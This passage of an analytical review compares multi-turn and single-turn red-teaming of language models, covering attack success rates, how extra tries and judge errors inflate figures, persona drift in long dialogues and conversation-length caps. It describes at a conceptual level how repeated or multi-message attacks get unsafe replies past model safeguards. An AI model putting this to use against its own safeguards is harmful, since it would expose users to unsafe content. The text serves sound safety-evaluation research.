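The rates for conversations are also measured per attack. Each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack was probably higher than the figures in the table. Each model was tested on only about 466 of these attacks, so a rate near 12% has a margin of error of roughly three points. Differences among the safer models may well be due to chance.

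Conley and Chang tested bare models, without the system prompts and filters that surround them in products. Just switching on Grok's reasoning halved its rate in conversations, so the setup can matter as much as the choice of model. They also chose prompts partly because they were known to work, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary users see unsafe replies. Cisco sells AI security products and benefits from a finding that models need additional protection, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, though the report is open about most of these limits.

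### What a developer's own tests add

Developers can test conversations on the finished service as well as on the bare model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, and that the safety instructions on claude.ai also improved its handling of harmful requests in conversations. In a new multi-turn test on elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8. These results give some reason to expect better behaviour from a product than from the bare models that Cisco tested. But a comparison with the previous model mainly shows whether behaviour got worse, and gives little indication of how often a determined user succeeds.

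The card's suicide and self-harm results are more informative. The model's replies to single messages were 99.28% harmless, but it passed 69% of conversations. If the only cause were a 0.72% chance of failure in each reply, the pass rate for a conversation of n replies would be 0.9928^n. It would take about 51 replies to bring this down to 69%, and about 34 to reach 78%, the top of the margin of error. Unless the conversations were very long, something else must have contributed, such as harder scenarios, stricter marking or a model that becomes less careful as the user goes on.

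### Is it the conversation or the extra attempts?

A sceptic could object that attackers do better in conversations mainly because they get more tries. Someone who asks the same question in ten new chats also gets ten tries, and success there wouldn't show a special weakness in long conversations.

The objection has a sound basis in how researchers count successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, one of which had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first method drew 392 replies for each harmful goal and kept the one most likely to count as a success. The second had a single reply. A request that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with a probability of

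1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

The higher rate was therefore no evidence of a better method. In an experiment of their own, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that makes its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 special attack methods in an earlier study, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reached 88%. (The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful.)

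These examples don't involve conversations, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with one message and 35% of the time in a four-message conversation. Nearly all of that increase could come from the extra tries, since four separate attempts at 10% would succeed at least once 1 − 0.9^4 = 34% of the time. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly warns that when multi-turn attacks are compared, a higher success rate may simply reflect more tries.

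A fair comparison gives both settings the same goals, judge, number of replies and way of counting success. The medical test's results are detailed enough for a rough comparison. Adding the unsafe rates of the four replies gives the average number of unsafe replies per conversation. The equivalent figure for four new chats is four times the unsafe rate of the first reply, assuming the same question fails equally often each time.

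| Model | Unsafe replies in four new chats | Unsafe replies in one chat with four messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.27 | 0.75 |

GPT-4.1-mini gave almost twice as many unsafe replies in the conversation as in the same number of separate single-turn attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. Claude gave fewer in the conversation, so a persistent user seeking unsafe replies would have done better to keep starting again.

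The answer changes if the attacker needs only one unsafe reply. Four new chats with GPT-4.1-mini would have produced at least one for up to 1 − 0.652^4 = 82% of the questions. The real figure would be lower because some questions are riskier than others. The conversation produced an unsafe reply for at least 78.8% of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that it gave this attacker any advantage.

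*MultiBreak* (2026) counted one attempt in each setting and found that conversations exposed more failures than single adversarial prompts with the same goals. This is some evidence that the difference is not just due to extra attempts, but it is not conclusive, because one attempt at a conversation still gives the attacker several messages.

A better experiment would let the attacker learn from each refusal and send an improved message in a new chat, where the model cannot see the earlier attempts. If this worked as well as one long conversation, the danger would come from what the attacker learns. If it worked less well, the conversation history would be influencing the model. Developers need to know which is true, because training a model to resist its own context would do little against an attacker who starts a new chat each time.

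The judge could still distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if two systems are unsafe half the time, a judge that is 80% accurate on each can report 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens when the judge misses more unsafe replies from the first system and wrongly flags more safe replies from the second. A judge might likewise make different kinds of mistakes on the tenth reply of a conversation than on the first.

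### What length does to quality

Long conversations can also make a model both safer and less useful. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the role of a fictional character, such as a vampire or an incompetent office manager, and kept them talking for more than 100 exchanges. The users weren't trying to provoke the model. In some dialogues they interviewed the character about itself, and in others they asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

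The researchers then cut each dialogue off at ten points, from beginning to end, and added a test question. This let them compare replies to the same question after histories of different lengths. To test safety, they used XSTest's harmless and harmful questions.

At the start of the dialogue, models that played a character answered more harmful questions and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a role. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of the harmful questions and became more like the models without a role. Refusals of harmless questions increased only in the interviews. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about how to stage a fictional massacre for a television show, but refused it after 102 exchanges.

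This probably happens because the instruction to play a character loses influence as the conversation gets longer. The models also became worse at imitating the character's style and knowledge, especially when the user asked for help with tasks. The change would suit users who want a safe assistant but not those who came to talk to a character, such as a vampire. The models became better at following general instructions during the interviews. In the task dialogues, this ability improved at first and later declined, even for models without a role.

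These dialogues were synthetic and longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, the collection of real conversations, so they show what can happen at the extreme rather than in a typical chat. They also don't contradict the adversarial results, because there is no reason to expect a long history of innocent small talk to have the same effect as a long history of pressure.

In February 2023, Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. A cap reduces the risk in each conversation because there are fewer replies that could go wrong. For a user who then opens another chat, it reduces the total risk only if the risk per reply grows as a conversation gets longer. In the earlier example with rising risk, six replies in one chat give a 12.6% chance of at least one failure, while two chats of three replies give 7.8%. With a constant 1% risk per reply, the chance is 5.9% either way.

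A cap on conversation length makes the user start again with a model that has forgotten everything, which hardly matters for a quick question but ruins a long piece of work. If the model becomes more careful under pressure, as Claude did in the medical test, a cap could even help an attacker by erasing the messages that made it careful.

### What single-turn tests still do well

Single-turn tests take little enough effort to run in large numbers. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts but held only about 97 conversations with each. With so many prompts, they could see which kinds of content caused the most trouble. Attacks seeking hate speech succeeded most often, at 27.53% across all the models, followed by profanity at 26.46%. The conversations usually included only five attacks per model in each category, so one more success would raise a rate by 20 percentage points.

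Single-turn tests are also easy to repeat. A developer can send the same messages to a model before and after a change in training and attribute a clear difference to the change. In a live conversation, the attacker reacts to the new replies, so the two versions soon face different messages. A conversation with prewritten user messages is a useful compromise. In the medical test, the live attacker raised GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate by 44 points, and prewritten messages raised it by about 24.

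The cause of a failure is also easier to find in a single-turn test, because there is only one message to examine and the developer can change a word and try again. If the model fails on the twelfth reply of a conversation, the cause may lie in any earlier message from the user or the model.

Many failures occur in the first reply. Both models in the medical test gave an unsafe reply to about a third of the opening questions, before the attacker had applied any pressure. Fixing only those replies would have made both models much safer for patients who ask once and act on the answer.
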